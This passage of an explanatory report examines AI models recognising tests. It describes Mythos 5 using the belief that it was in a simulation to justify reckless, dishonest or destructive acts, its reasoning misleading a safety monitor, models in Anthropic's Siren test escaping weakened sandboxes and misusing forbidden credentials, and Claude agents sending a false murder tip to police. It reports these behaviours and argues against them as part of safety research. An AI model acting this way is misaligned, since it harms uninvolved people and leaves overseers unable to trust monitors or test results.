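Anthropic looked for hidden doubts in Mythos 5's internal activity. One tool that translates this activity into ordinary language produced a "this is real" signal in 44 of 234 actions where the model's written reasoning called the environment simulated. Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because the tool can invent explanations. The researchers did not find that the model was aware of being dishonest.

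The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a second model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's explanation is no longer an independent check on it. This one flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could see only the instructions, actions and tool results.

Training may have contributed to the bias. Many training environments are simulated, so a model that assumes it is in a simulation is usually right during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this assumption to justify reckless, dishonest or destructive acts. Anthropic found no single cause, and these acts became less common as training went on.

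Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people judge its models. Anthropic also relied heavily on other models to classify the results. It signed an agreement with the testing organisation METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

METR does not appear to have published findings on the Claude incidents by late November 2026. Three of its other publications are easy to confuse with that investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an attack by OpenAI's agents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's own report from August. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research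 is also separate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones, then asked questions such as whether a session had served a practical purpose. The models' AUROC, the same measure used for image detectors, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. *EvalDetectBench* also summarises a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for sessions where a model worked as an agent.

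Even the best of the 12 models would often be wrong if it acted on these judgements. If its scores for tests and real sessions follow bell curves of equal width, and it mistakes 5% of real sessions for tests, its AUROC of 0.89 means it recognises about 54% of tests. If half of all sessions are tests, about 91% of the sessions it labels as tests are tests, but this falls to about 10% if only one session in 100 is a test.

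The models also tended to mistake real work for tests. In one part of the study, six models judged records of real coding work, and about half of their answers called it a test. The questions may have encouraged this by mentioning tests. Sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 seemed more real to all six judges than sessions by GPT or Gemini models.

Li and colleagues regard direct questioning as an upper limit on how often models notice a test without prompting, provided the models answer honestly. Counting how often models mention a test in their reasoning gives a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

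Researchers can also look for signs in a model's internal activity that it distinguishes tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models and separated test prompts from real ones in all of them, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also found internal signals that differ between tests and real use. These signals show that the information is present in the model, but they don't show that the model uses it to decide what to do.

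More realistic tests may only partly solve the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task. Developers can make files and tools more realistic, but some dangers arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to AI models. A well-informed model therefore has good reason to suspect a test as soon as it is assigned such work.

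An AI system that suspects it is being tested may behave well or badly. In November 2026, Anthropic released Siren, a test with 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes. Each had something useful but forbidden outside it, such as a login credential. All ran inside another sandbox with no internet connection, according to *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026).

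Mythos 5 misused the forbidden material in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while four newer models did so in 0.6% to 1.6%. The newer models also wrote that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the older two. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the researchers don't know whether the newer models' caution comes from suspecting a test or from training.

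If it comes from suspicion, the models could be less careful in ordinary use. But Oscar O'Rahilly, one of the researchers, said other experiments suggested that Claude may keep to limits better when it thinks a situation is real. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the Siren rates are not estimates of how often such misuse happens in everyday work.

### A small chance that the target is real

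An agent can be right to suspect a simulation and still be wrong to attack. Let q be the probability that the target is real and nobody has authorised an attack on it. If the agent attacks such a target, the harm is H. If it holds back when the target is only part of an exercise, the operator loses the benefit of the exercise, B. Weighing costs in the same way as for the lorries, attacking is better on average only if

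q < B / (B + H)

Suppose that breaking into a real company does 1,000 times as much harm as spoiling an exercise. The agent should then attack only if q is below about 0.1%. Mythos 5's first answer, 5%, was 50 times that threshold, and even the low end of its revised answer, 1%, was ten times as high. A small chance that the target was real was therefore enough reason to stop.

Opus 4.7's estimates gave an even clearer reason to stop. When researchers asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company unconnected with the exercise, and 47% that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. The 25% risk was still unacceptable, even though an arrangement was more likely.

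The models needed only weak evidence to conclude that they could not do harm, but strong evidence to conclude that they could. The standards should have been reversed, because wrongly assuming that an action is harmless is the worse mistake. An AI system can reasonably take a safer road when it is unsure whether a missile has hit a bridge, but it can't justify attacking a company on the grounds that the company might not exist.

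Mythos 5 wrote several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. These steps were not themselves harmful, but its reasoning covered only whether a plan would succeed in both cases, and a careful agent also has to check that the plan would be acceptable in both.

### Choosing acts that are acceptable either way

An agent can often avoid estimating q by choosing an act that would be acceptable whether its environment is real or simulated.

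| Act | If the environment is simulated | If it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the machine named in the task | Useful | Acceptable, with the owner's permission |
| Attack another company's system | May solve the exercise | Harms people who never agreed to take part |
| Stop and report an unexpected internet connection | May lose one exercise | Prevents harm |

The rule allows a model to attack a named machine with the owner's permission, whether the machine is real or simulated, because security companies break into real systems with their owners' consent. The limits of that permission therefore matter more than whether the machine is real.

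The rule also makes tests more informative, because if a model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, recognising one doesn't change the result. Somebody who wants help with a real attack also gains nothing by telling the model that the attack is simulated.

Treating everything as real is a slightly different rule, because an agent could mistake a staged emergency for a real one and report it through a live connection. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* describes a later disclosure that Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police website to claim that it might have information about a murder. Other Claude agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The report leaves open whether the models thought the websites were real, but sending the police a false witness statement would break the rule either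 way, because the website might be real.

Under this rule, a cautious agent will sometimes abandon a harmless exercise, and evaluators may then underestimate what it can do. An agent that stops at every oddity is also tiresome to use. Anthropic left some training on when to accept failure out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because there was weak evidence that the training made the model lazy. Employees found the resulting model much more usable, but Anthropic now thinks that the training was not particularly responsible for the laziness and that leaving it out was a mistake.

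Clear instructions and an easy way to stop can reduce this problem. When the internal research model could end a replayed task without penalty by giving a valid reason, it always did so within four turns of finding that its target had gone. When researchers offered the same option later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in only 40% of replays. In the Siren tests, giving models six rules and a description of the sandbox reduced attempts to leave it by 68% to 96%, according to Clubic. Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of cases, so operators also need barriers that don't depend on the model's judgement.

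Caution also gives other people a way to stop an agent. A criminal could use the banner that restrained Opus 4.7 to keep a security company's agent away from his server. An agent therefore needs to receive its permissions through a channel that the target's owner can't alter, and to ask its operator when a banner contradicts those permissions.

Sometimes no act is acceptable in both cases. Suppose an emergency system receives an order to evacuate a village below a failing dam, but the order may be part of a drill. People may be hurt if the system sends everyone onto the roads at night for a drill, and they may drown if it waits while the dam is failing. It can first look for a milder step, such as waking the wardens and asking someone at the dam to check the water. If there is no time for that, it has to weigh how likely each case is and how much harm each mistake would do.

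The rule also needs probabilities because almost any act would be unacceptable under some imaginable hypothesis. A routine software update, for example, might switch off a hospital that nobody has mentioned. An agent that refused to act whenever such a possibility existed could do almost nothing. It has to ignore possibilities that are unlikely enough given the harm involved, but a live internet connection left open by mistake is too likely to ignore.
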